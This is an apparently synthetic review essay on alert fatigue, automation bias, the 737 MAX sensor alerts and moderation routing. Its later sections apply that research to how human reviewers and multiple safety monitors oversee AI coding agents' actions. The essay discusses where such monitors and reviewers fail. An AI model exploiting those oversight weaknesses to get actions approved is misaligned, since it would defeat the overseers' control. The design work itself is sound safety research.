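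*The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes the drug alert system at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore. When a doctor tried to sign the orders from a session, a window appeared that listed interactions, allergies and duplicate orders in the same font and colour. The doctor could click "Erase Order", which counted as accepting the alert, or "Override", which placed the order anyway. To see exactly which medicines interacted and how severely, the doctor had to click "Details".

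### What an override means

Clinicians override most drug interaction alerts. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) found in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* that physicians at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts in 2020. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports an override rate of 88.2% for 38,409 alerts at a large teaching hospital, although the system classed them all as very severe.

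A doctor can override an alert and still act on it. In the Saudi hospital, the most common reasons for overrides were that the physician would follow the recommendation to monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27%). So in about 60% of overrides, physicians said they would take the advice but keep the prescription. Their stated reasons do not show whether they did.

An expert has to review the patient's case to tell whether an override was justified. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports that doctors in intensive care override about 90% of interaction alerts, and that 84% of those overrides appear appropriate. At those rates, of every 100 alerts, doctors would override about 76 rightly and 14 wrongly, and accept 10. Even if all 10 accepted alerts were important, doctors would have dismissed 14 of the 24 important alerts, despite being right in most of their overrides.

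Other experts found fewer mistakes. Pharmacists at the teaching hospital made a recommendation in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit, and in those cases the doctor had not acted. The estimates differ partly because the experts applied different standards, and partly because one badly designed rule can fill a system with useless alerts. One pair of blood thinners accounted for almost half of the teaching hospital's alerts.

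### Overload and learned distrust

Clinicians may stop responding to alerts because of overload, which means they get too many to pick out the important ones in the time they have. They may also stop responding, even when they have time to check, because they have learned from false alarms that the alerts are usually wrong. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. Fewer alerts or less other work should relieve overload, but distrust should fade only if alerts are right more often.

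False alarms are common because engineers set thresholds low so that a system misses as few dangers as possible, as Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) explain in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*. Herdt, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2025), in *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms*, distinguish false alarms from nuisance alarms, which may be correct but provide no information that operators did not already expect.

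Laboratory experiments can isolate distrust by changing only how often alarms are true. In the first experiment in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), the share of participants who responded to nearly every alarm was 8% when half of the alarms were true and 90% when nine in ten were. Many more participants ignored almost all alarms when fewer than about four in ten were true. Giving participants a way to check whether an alarm was true greatly reduced the cry-wolf effect.

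Hospital records make the causes harder to separate. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) covers 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York City, who received about 1.27 million reminders, such as prompts to offer a vaccine, and 326,000 drug alerts over three and a half years. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders but almost none of the drug alerts, so the reminder data are more useful for studying what affects acceptance.

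Clinicians with more patients or more visits accepted reminders about as often as those with fewer, but each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate. About a quarter of the reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats was associated with a 10% lower acceptance rate.

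If each added reminder really caused a 30% drop, more reminders would soon become self-defeating. With *n* reminders per visit, the number that a clinician accepts would be proportional to

*n* × 0.7ⁿ

The total number of reminders that clinicians accept peaks when they receive about three per visit. The median clinician already received 3.2, so a further reminder would have reduced the total accepted.

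Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians with one another, so low acceptance may be a cause of more reminders and repeats as well as a result of them. A clinician who ignores a vaccine reminder will probably see it again at the patient's next visit. Clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time overrode 88% of its repeats, compared with 52% for those who accepted it the first time.

Ancker and colleagues treat repeated alerts as a source of overload, since clinicians have to review and dismiss them. But repeats fit learned distrust equally well, because a clinician who had a good reason to dismiss a warning last month has reason to expect nothing new from it today. The lack of any link with patient numbers is some evidence against simple overload, although yearly totals don't measure how rushed a clinician was on a particular day.

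People might also get used to an alert, however useful it is. Ancker and colleagues looked for this in six newly introduced reminders. Only the reminder about flu vaccination for patients over 65 showed an early peak in acceptance followed by a fall, and many of those patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season. Six reminders are too few to rule the effect out, and in an earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite, clinicians' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

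A newer study, *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, followed a single, very specific alert for longer. The alert warns about anti-inflammatory painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. It appeared at most about 600 times a year, and doctors accepted it 60% of the time in both 2020 and 2024, with no significant change in between. The published counts also imply that doctors accepted 96% of alerts for patients who had never used such a drug, but only 40% for patients who had. Doctors seem to have responded to how informative the alert was.

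In interviews reported in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some hospital staff said poor alerts tired them less because they had stopped relying on them. A company that asks its reviewers whether flags tire them could therefore be falsely reassured by people who no longer read the flags.

Most of the evidence on bedside alarms is also self-reported by staff. Lewandowska, Weisbrot and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, reviewed seven studies of 389 nurses, mostly in intensive care. They cite estimates that a nurse deals with 150 to 400 alarms per patient in a shift and that 85–99% of alarms are false or clinically unimportant. One unit in their review counted only 64% as false. The nurses said that false alarms reduced their trust, but the studies did not measure whether they responded more slowly or less often.

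Feedback can restore some trust in an alarm system that outperforms its users. Wiczorek and Meyer had 80 students sort good products from faulty ones with help from an alarm system that was either better or worse at the task than they were. Students with the better system relied on it too little, but those who were told after each decision whether they had been right relied on it more and performed better. Feedback did not stop the other students from following the worse system.

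### Ranking alerts and removing the weakest

A hospital can respond to distrust by making serious alerts look different from minor ones. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, compared two hospitals that used the same service to detect interactions. One displayed alerts differently according to severity, and the other displayed them all alike. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* reports that clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the first hospital and 34% at the second.

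Clinicians could not override the tiered system's hard stop for the most severe interactions, so the 100% figure does not measure their attention. The comparison is fairer for moderately severe alerts, of which clinicians accepted 29% at the tiered hospital and 10% at the other. This difference may have causes other than tiering, since the hospitals had different staff and ordering systems, and the researchers analysed existing records instead of assigning displays at random.

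A severity label also has less effect if most of the alerts that carry it are false. Prescribers at the teaching hospital overrode 88% of alerts labelled very severe. The software searched for overlapping prescriptions over too long a period and did not account for patients' test results. Severity describes how bad the harm would be if it happened, and a very severe interaction can be very unlikely in a particular patient. A monitor's score for an agent's action could also fail to separate severity from likelihood.

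A hospital can switch some alerts off instead of ranking them. Johns Hopkins Bayview stopped showing drug interaction alerts of intermediate severity in January 2014. Over the next five months, the share of medication orders that produced any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. Among orders with only one alert, acceptance of interaction alerts rose from 2.1% to 3.9%.

That rise may not mean that doctors became more attentive. The earlier figure covers intermediate and severe alerts together, and the later one covers only severe alerts. Doctors would have produced the earlier average by accepting 3.9% of severe alerts, as they did later, and about 1.5% of intermediate ones. The other kinds of alert are a better test, because the hospital had not changed their thresholds. Acceptance of duplicate-order alerts stayed at 7.7%, and acceptance of allergy alerts fell from 21.4% to 17.9%, so doctors did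 not visibly give the remaining alerts the attention they had saved.

A larger Dutch trial had a better outcome. *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2019) describes its design. Nine intensive care units switched, in random order, to a system that gave alerts only for high-risk drug combinations. Among 9,887 patients, staff administered 12% fewer high-risk combinations, after adjustment for differences between patients and units. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* adds that patients had shorter stays in intensive care and that staff monitored more of the high-risk combinations appropriately.

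This is stronger evidence than an acceptance rate, because the trial measured which drugs patients received. But only five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before. The other four went from no alerts to a few good ones, so the 12% combines the effects of removing poor alerts and adding useful ones.

No trial of this size has yet tested tiered alerts. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a recent review, found that tiered alerts, mandatory reasons for overrides and software that learns which alerts to suppress had each proved feasible only at single sites.

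### Alarms that show how likely the danger is

An ordinary alarm is either on or off, while a graded alarm, also called a likelihood alarm, has extra levels that show how likely the danger is to be real, such as yellow for "possible" and red for "probable". Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed such alarms in 1988. Their experiment had only four participants. With graded alarms, the participants made better decisions when the workload was high, but they did no better on their other task.

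Psychologists in Berlin later ran larger experiments. In Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk's *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, 44 students supervised a simulated chemical plant. They did sums to order supplies while an alarm system checked 100 containers, 30 of them faulty. When it raised an alert, they had five seconds to decide whether to repair the container, which they could not inspect. They lost two points for each good container they repaired and each faulty one they missed.

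All the systems gave alerts for the same 68 containers, of which about 29 were faulty, and differed only in how much information each alert gave the student. The on/off system had one type of alarm, which was right 43% of the time. The three-level system split these alerts into 16 red alarms (88% right) and 52 yellow warnings (29% right). The four-level system split the warnings again, into 18 amber (50% right) and 34 yellow (18% right). The students knew these percentages.

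The last two columns below follow from how often students responded to each level and how often that level was right.

| System | Alerts that students responded to (of 68) | Needed repairs (of 29) | Needless repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| On/off | 38 | about 16 | about 22 |
| Three levels | 28 | about 17 | about 11 |
| Four levels | 29 | about 20 | about 9 |

Graded alarms significantly reduced needless repairs. The number of faulty containers that students missed did not differ significantly, although a difference of three or four could easily go undetected in a study of this size. Students responded to every red alarm but to only one of the 34 yellow warnings in the four-level system, so they still ignored many alerts, though mostly those least likely to be right.

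Students in this experiment did equally well at the second task, ordering supplies, with all three systems. But in an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, which Wiczorek and colleagues summarise, participants with graded alarms did better at it than those with on/off alarms. The on/off group in the earlier experiment responded to 70% of its alarms, compared with about 55% in this one, so graded alarms could save more time.

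Some participants in the earlier experiment could also open the raw data to check an alert, as a reviewer can open a directory. With on/off alarms, they checked 92% of the alerts. With graded alarms, they checked 92% of the warnings but only 37% of the red alarms, and responded to most of the other red alarms immediately. Both groups made equally few mistakes, but the group with graded alarms got more of their other work done. Checking an alert was quick and showed for certain whether it was correct, which is seldom true of checking an agent's command.

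Ignoring alarms was also less of a mistake in these experiments than it would be in a hospital. A missed fault and a needless repair each lost students two points, and students with the on/off system would have made about 40 errors by responding to every alarm but only about 30 by ignoring them all. Ignoring yellow warnings was sensible for the same reason. If the penalty for a missed fault had been fifty times that for a needless repair, as in Turan's model of agent review, the students should have responded to every yellow warning. A low grade on a review screen could therefore do harm if reviewers take it to mean "safe".

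Graded alarms have not always helped. Wickens and Colcombe (2007) found in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* that student pilots did no better with three alert levels than with two. The levels showed how close another aircraft was, which is not quite the same as how likely an alert is to be right.

### More interruptions or more detail

A second monitor can affect a reviewer by raising its own alerts, which adds interruptions, or by adding information to alerts the reviewer would have seen anyway. Evidence about one of these effects is a poor guide to the other.

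Much of the discouraging evidence from hospitals concerns interruptions. Shaw, Shaw and Janes (2026), in *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, reviewed 67 studies of devices that continuously measure patients' heart rate, breathing and other signs. On general wards, nurses usually take these measurements every four to six hours, so the devices create alarms that did not exist before. Of the 48 studies that dealt with alerts, 30 reported negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. These counts don't measure the size of the effects, and Shaw and colleagues did not grade the studies' quality, so a small survey counts as much as a careful trial. The devices detected deterioration earlier, but this did not consistently shorten patients' stays or reduce transfers to intensive care.

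All three systems in the Berlin experiments interrupted people equally often, so the experiments tested the effect of detail in the alerts. The benefit they found supports showing reviewers a graded combined score instead of only the word "flagged". It is not evidence for showing each monitor's result separately, because each student saw a single colour that the system had already worked out and never had to reconcile a red light from one monitor with a green light from another.

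A follow-up in the same laboratory, with 59 participants, compared the two approaches directly by adding an on/off system with a higher threshold, which gave an alarm only where the four-level system would have shown amber or red. About 69% of its alarms were correct. It missed more faulty containers than any other system, but its users missed the fewest because they responded to its alarms so consistently. Its users were also the best at telling faulty containers from good ones, followed by people with the four-level system.

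A company cannot always copy this, because nearly a third of the containers were faulty, whereas dangerous actions by agents are so rare that even a strict threshold may produce mostly false alarms. If the company keeps its low threshold, making the alarms less intrusive may not help much. Herdt and colleagues muted alarms and made them less conspicuous when eye-tracking suggested that the operator already expected them. The 24 students in their study preferred this to ordinary alarms but did not perform significantly better.

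Which kind of evidence applies depends on how a company connects its monitors. If three monitors each open their own prompt for the same deletion, the reviewer has to dismiss three messages about one event, much like the repeated reminders that clinicians rarely accepted. If the software combines the three verdicts in one prompt, the number of interruptions depends only on the rule for when that prompt appears, and showing the separate scores adds only the time it takes to read them.

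## Cockpit instruments that contradict each other

Cockpits have long had something like a per-monitor display. Gauges, computer messages and warning lights appear side by side, and some of them cover the same thing. When these disagree, pilots sometimes have only seconds to decide which to believe. Researchers have studied how well pilots make that decision. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, investigators examined both the warnings and the software that acted on a faulty reading.

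### Students with a fallible assistant

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the classic experiment on automation bias in 1999. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) summarises it, and Skitka's NASA report, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving circle on target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response.

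Of the 100 events, the aid announced 88 correctly, missed six and gave a wrong instruction for the other six. Students with the aid knew that it could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses when the aid was right (88 events) | 94% | 82% |
| Events missed when the aid was silent (6 events) | 41% | 3% |
| Wrong instructions followed (6 events) | 65% | none given |

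The evidence against each wrong instruction was on the same screen, yet 23% of the students with the aid followed all six, and only one student followed none. On average, they underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility made more mistakes of both kinds.

Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events, compared with about 84 for students without it. If the students had kept reacting the same way, the aid would have done more harm than good once it failed on more than roughly one event in five. That calculation counts every mistake equally. If the aid had missed the dangerous events, the students would have been better off without it.

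### Reminders, partners and equal visibility

Skitka's follow-up experiments tested several remedies. In one, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, with both members responsible for watching the instruments. Half of the participants saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid. Neither the partner nor the label significantly reduced mistakes.

Students who were taught about both kinds of mistake beforehand followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. Telling students only that they must verify every instruction did not help significantly, and no training reduced the number of missed events. A permanent reminder on a review screen to "check before approving" may therefore achieve little.

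These results could mean that people don't look at the other instruments, or that they look but give them too little weight. To find out which, Skitka gave 70 students a written scenario in which a computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. The students decided 18 times which engine to shut down, as the stated reliabilities of the computer and the gauges varied. They followed the computer about half the time and usually chose whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that people who follow wrong instructions mostly don't look for contrary evidence.

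This is some of the best support for showing reviewers each monitor's result together with how often it errs. But the scenario also removed the joystick task and the time pressure, so equal visibility may not explain the whole effect. A programmer busy with other work could read only one of three visible scores.

People also did not always give equal weight to sources that were equally visible. In another scenario, about 60 students decided whether to shut down a nuclear reactor when only one source indicated a problem. They followed the computer in 68% of their choices when it was that source, and the gauges in 69% when they were. The preference for shutting down was stronger when an overheating reactor would endanger the public. Reviewers might likewise give one monitor's flag more weight than two monitors that found nothing, which would be sensible for an irreversible deletion but wasteful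 for a temporary file.

### Pilots and a false fire warning

Professional pilots made similar mistakes in *Automation Bias* (1998), a study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues. During a simulated flight, the pilots saw a false computer message indicating an engine fire. The researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of a fire. Aviation Today reports that virtually all of them shut the engine down. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running.

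Some pilots also remembered evidence that had not existed, which Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, calls "phantom memory". These pilots justified the shutdown by recalling several other signs of fire, but Mosier does not give a count of them. A second study, published in 2001, found the same effect. Experience did not protect these pilots, just as it did not protect the radiologists who were misled by wrong ratings.

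Phantom memory matters for audits of human review. Reviewers asked why they blocked an action may sincerely cite a file they never opened, so a log of what they opened would be better evidence than their explanation.

The fire-warning result does not show how the pilots would have reacted without the computer message. Aviation Today mentions a separate study with a comparison group, in which 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the problem automatically. Mosier adds that pilots in the 1998 study who felt more accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Those pilots may already have been more careful, so the finding does not show that holding reviewers accountable would make them careful.

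Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" for errors like these. They argue that it implies a single cause and encourages organisations to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address all the causes. Skitka's results partly support this argument, since training reduced one kind of error but not the other.

Pilots sometimes do notice when instruments conflict. In a 2007 experiment that Mosier summarises, pilots who saw contradictory information took longer to reach a diagnosis, examined more information and double-checked more of it. But under time pressure they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses, and contradictory information made these effects worse. Showing disagreement is therefore most likely to help reviewers who have time to investigate it.

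Mosier also warns that simple displays can hide what a number means. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg, apparently because its pilots intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. The aircraft was in a mode where the same setting, "–33", commanded a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. Similarly, scores of 0.9 from two monitors can mean different things.

### Two sensors on the 737 MAX

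The angle of attack is the angle at which a wing meets the oncoming air. If it becomes too steep, the wing stalls and loses lift. The 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, each with a small vane that turns in the airflow. The left sensor feeds the captain's instruments and the right one feeds the first officer's. The aircraft's computers also use the readings to correct airspeed and altitude, so one faulty sensor can make several instruments disagree.

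The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up at high angles of attack. Boeing added software called MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, to counter this. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes how the original version worked:

1. MCAS could act when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted.
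2. If either sensor gave a high enough reading, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It did not need the other sensor to agree.
3. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels.
4. If they did so and the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again after five seconds.

Boeing had also planned an "AOA DISAGREE" alert for every MAX, to appear when the two sensors' readings differed by at least 10 degrees for 10 seconds. But the display software showed the alert only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which about a fifth of airlines had chosen.

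Boeing's engineers discovered the fault in 2017, and the company decided that it did not affect safety. AINonline's *Boeing Describes Why Max Did Not Carry Disagree Alert* (2019) reports that Boeing told the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) only after the first crash. Boeing denies in its *737 MAX Updates* that it disabled the alert intentionally and maintains that pilots do not need it to fly safely.

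### What the missing alert would have changed

Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right on the Lion Air flight and 59 degrees higher on the Ethiopian flight. On both flights, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, including more than 20 times in the last six minutes of the Lion Air flight.

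The strongest case for the alert comes from the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. A different crew had the same problem, cut electric power to the stabiliser and reached Jakarta by adjusting it by hand. The captain reported that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed and that a warning light had come on, but did not report the uncommanded nose-down movements. An engineer in Jakarta completed only part of the procedures for the reported problems and returned the aircraft to service. Even the full procedures did not include a test of the angle-of-attack readings.

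Indonesian investigators concluded that the missing alert had deprived maintenance engineers of a useful clue. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, they reasoned that the crew could not record the alert because it never appeared, so the engineers could not use it to identify the badly calibrated sensor. If the engineers had replaced the sensor that night, the next flight might have gone normally. The alert would have been most useful to them because they had hours to work on the aircraft.

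It is much less clear that the alert would have saved the crew of flight 610 once they were in the air. Its procedure warned of possible airspeed and altitude errors but gave the pilots no action to take. Boeing had not told them that MCAS existed, and the alert would not have stopped the system. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that the investigators listed nine contributing factors. The missing alert was one of them, and the investigators did not claim that the alert alone would have prevented the accident.

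Agent review could divide the work in a similar way. A notice that two monitors disagree about a command may not help a programmer much, but a security team that later sees the same disagreement across many sessions might trace it to a broken monitor. A company should therefore record disagreements between monitors even if it does not show them in the approval prompt.

### Several alerts from one fault

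The pilots in both accidents did get other signs of disagreement. The NTSB notes that the faulty sensor reading set off alerts that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, as well as the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* reports that the Ethiopian captain saw the indicated airspeed drop from 170 to 156 knots and a guidance bar move rapidly to 10 degrees below the horizon.

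Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement and promptly follow the procedure for a "runaway stabiliser", which includes switching off its electric power. In its simulator tests, Boeing moved the stabiliser as MCAS would but did not simulate a faulty sensor, so the test pilots did not get the other alerts. None of the three crews on the two accident flights and the earlier Lion Air flight responded as Boeing had assumed.

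The crew of flight 610 responded to the airspeed alert and began the checklist for unreliable airspeed. One step required them to compare instruments in steady flight, but MCAS kept preventing steady flight. They never identified the runaway stabiliser. *The Skill Assumption* argues that the crews in the two crashes lacked a trigger to start the right checklist more than the ability to recall it.

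The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots' responses. It recommended that manufacturers account for every alert a fault could produce, and that the FAA develop better ways to test assumptions about pilots. It also called for systems that show pilots the most urgent action when many alerts appear at once. The board drew a parallel with Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. French investigators had found that a succession of failure messages did not help the crew diagnose the blockage in the airspeed probes.

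These conclusions rest on accident data and earlier research. The NTSB did not compare crews who saw all the alerts with crews who saw only the stabiliser moving. It also acknowledged that training, system design and past experience affect pilots' responses. Mosier's finding that contradictory information worsens the effects of time pressure makes the explanation more plausible.

Three monitors could likewise turn one cause into several warnings. In the directory deletion, a single link to an outside folder might lead one monitor to warn about scope, another about data loss and a third about permissions. One message that names the link and suggests opening it would be clearer than three alarms. Boeing's tests also suggest that planted cases should include all the warnings a real fault would set off. Showing reviewers only one warning when a real fault would produce three may make them look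 more capable than they are.

### Stopping the system when its sensors disagree

After the first accident, Boeing began to redesign MCAS. When the FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, it required software that compares the readings from the two sensors. If the readings differ by more than a set amount, the software disables MCAS for the rest of the flight and notifies the pilots. The new MCAS can also act only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and the pilots can always overcome MCAS by pulling on the control column. The disagreement alert now works on every MAX, and Boeing stopped charging airlines for the optional indicator.

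The alert and the comparison use the same two readings. The alert helps only if a pilot notices it, understands it and acts in time, whereas the comparison stops MCAS even if both pilots are busy. On flight 610, the crew had two working disagreement alerts, but MCAS continued to act on the bad reading.

When only two sensors are available and they disagree, software can tell that one is probably wrong but often not which one, so the safe response is to stop using both for that purpose. A third sensor would allow a majority vote, but the vote would fail if two sensors went wrong in the same way. A vote among monitors would fail for the same reason if two that run on the same model made the same mistake.

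A company can apply the same idea by holding an agent's action when its monitors disagree. Holding a deletion, for example, delays it slightly and gives the reviewer a chance to look. This works best under two conditions, both of which applied to MCAS.

First, stopping must be safe. MCAS improved the aircraft's handling, but pilots could fly without it. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a database, however, might leave the data in a worse state than either finishing or never starting.

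Disagreement must also be a reliable sign of trouble. Both sensors measure nearly the same angle, so a gap of 20 degrees almost certainly means a fault. But monitors that look for different dangers can disagree even when they all work properly. By the earlier estimate, the two stages of Claude Code's classifier would disagree on 810 of every 10,000 harmless actions. Holding all of those for human review would restore much of the approval work that the classifier removed, so a company might hold only the irreversible ones.

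### A pilot's seconds and a reviewer's minutes

A pilot cannot pause the aircraft to investigate. On the accident flights, the first MCAS movement lasted nine or ten seconds, and the next could begin five seconds after the pilot's correction. The Ethiopian flight lasted about six minutes and the Lion Air flight about thirteen. An agent waiting for approval can usually wait longer, so a reviewer's time pressure comes mostly from a long queue or from wanting the work finished, and a company can relieve both.

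Pilots, on the other hand, have far more guidance. They rehearse emergencies in simulators, most alerts have a written procedure, and they know the first steps of the most urgent procedures by heart. Even so, *Line Pilot Performance of Memory Items*, which describes a study of pilots' errors on such steps, suggests that having to act from memory creates a sense of urgency that makes people faster but less accurate. Reviewers rarely need to act from memory, so for a disputed deletion, the screen could list the steps: open any links that lead outside the project, check for a backup, then decide.

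Stopping the system may also not undo what it has already done. Flight data suggest that the Ethiopian crew used the right switches to cut off MCAS, but the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down, and they had to keep pulling on the controls. About half a minute before the crash, power to the stabiliser appears to have been restored, and MCAS acted again. An agent's earlier commands can likewise cause damage that blocking the next one will not repair. If the monitors first disagree about an agent's fifth deletion, the reviewer needs to see the previous four before letting the agent continue.

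## Choosing what people review: content moderation and AI judges

A company that runs several monitors can choose which cases a person reviews, whereas pilots get whatever warnings the aircraft produces. Websites that host users' posts make the same choice in content moderation, which means finding and removing posts that break their rules. Like agent review, moderation involves a large number of cases, few of which are violations. But a site can usually restore a post it removed by mistake. People also often disagree about what breaks the rules, whereas someone can more often check whether an agent's command is dangerous.

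### From a score to a queue

A moderation classifier is a monitor that scores each post by how likely it is to break the rules. A site can automatically remove posts with very high scores, keep those with low scores, and queue the rest for human moderators. If only people may remove posts, the site can sort the queue by score so that moderators see the most likely violations first. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, describe sorting by score as the widely used approach.

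The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a newer division of labour in which language models settle easy cases quickly and help moderators with hard ones by highlighting the relevant policy clauses. It is less clear whether moderators also see the classifier's score. Kivlichan and colleagues list as an open question how to tell moderators about uncertainty.

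### Sending people the uncertain cases

A comment with a toxicity score of 0.99 is almost certainly toxic, so a moderator who checks it will usually just confirm the classifier's verdict. Kivlichan and colleagues therefore tested sending moderators the comments with scores closest to 0.5. They trained classifiers on Wikipedia discussions and tested them on other Wikipedia comments and on comments from about 50 news sites, where only 2.5% were toxic. A simulated moderator, who was always right, reviewed between 0.1% and 20% of the comments. If *α* is the share of comments that the moderator reviews,

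accuracy after review = classifier's accuracy + *α* × share of reviewed comments that the classifier got wrong

Suppose a classifier is right on 96% of comments and moderators review 5% of them. If the site picks the reviewed comments at random, 4% of them will be misclassified, and correcting those will raise overall accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. If 30% of the reviewed comments are misclassified, correcting them will raise accuracy by 1.5 points.

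Choosing comments for review by uncertainty gave better overall results than choosing them by toxicity. On the Wikipedia comments, this change helped more than any improvement to the classifier, including averaging ten models. But when moderators could review many comments, choosing by toxicity found more errors per review, because the classifiers' false alarms outnumbered the toxic comments they missed.

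These gains come only from choosing which cases people review, since what a screen shows can't influence a simulated moderator. They are also optimistic, because people find many of the same cases hard as the model does. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people whether wildlife-camera pictures contained an animal. An AI system had passed all 80 pictures to a person because its answers were uncertain. When participants did not see the AI's answer, they were right on 66% of the pictures it had got right, but on only 51% of those it had got wrong.

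If these people's answers replaced the AI's, they would correct half of its errors but make a third of its right answers wrong. Review would therefore improve accuracy only if the AI was wrong on more than about 40% of the pictures sent to reviewers. The AI was wrong on 42% of all the pictures where its confidence was low, so the gain from reviewing all of them would be tiny.

Routing also fails if a model is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. In *CreateScore* (2026), a small language model judged job applications against a list of criteria, and a larger model decided the cases on which the small one seemed least certain. The two models disagreed on 16% of those cases and on 19% of the rest. Routing found 11 of the 57 disagreements, while a random sample of the same size would have found about 13.

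Choosing cases for review by the AI's uncertainty can work well elsewhere. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested a cheap AI judge that gives a verdict and a probability but no reasons. Accepting its confident verdicts and sending the other 31% to GPT-6 gave slightly more accurate results than using GPT-6 for everything, at 41% of the cost. The judge's confidence predicted its accuracy less well when the wrong answer was written in a more elaborate style. A company therefore has to check that uncertainty predicts errors in its own cases.

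The threshold for human review depends on how much an error costs relative to a review. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a second model to predict whether a language model's moderation verdict was right. They assumed that a review costs 64% as much as an error. If reviewers are always right, a review is then worthwhile only when the verdict has more than a 64% chance of being wrong. An agent's mistaken, irreversible deletion might cost a thousand times as much as a review, so any chance of error above 0.1% would justify one. Under the formula in the paper, review is worthwhile at a lower chance of error than this calculation implies, because the formula counts both a cost for each missed error and a benefit for each one caught.

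### What predictions and highlights do to people's judgments

Experiments that changed what people saw have had less success. In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) showed 480 crowd workers 48 Wikipedia comments each. The workers guessed what share of people would call each comment toxic, choosing one of four ranges. Some saw a classifier's prediction, some saw the words it identified as toxic highlighted in red, and some saw both. Every group judged the same comments.

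| Shown with the comment | Accuracy | Agreed with classifier | Toxic comments missed | Harmless comments called toxic | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.4% | 43.2% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 43.6% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
| Prediction | 52.5% | 53.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
| Both | 52.4% | 53.3% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 |

No display significantly changed people's accuracy. Seeing the prediction made people agree with the classifier more often, whether or not the classifier was right. The researchers had deliberately chosen many comments that the classifier got wrong, so it was right on only 37.5% of the comments in the study, and people had little to gain by following it. With a better classifier, the same display would probably have raised people's accuracy without making them any better at spotting the classifier's mistakes.

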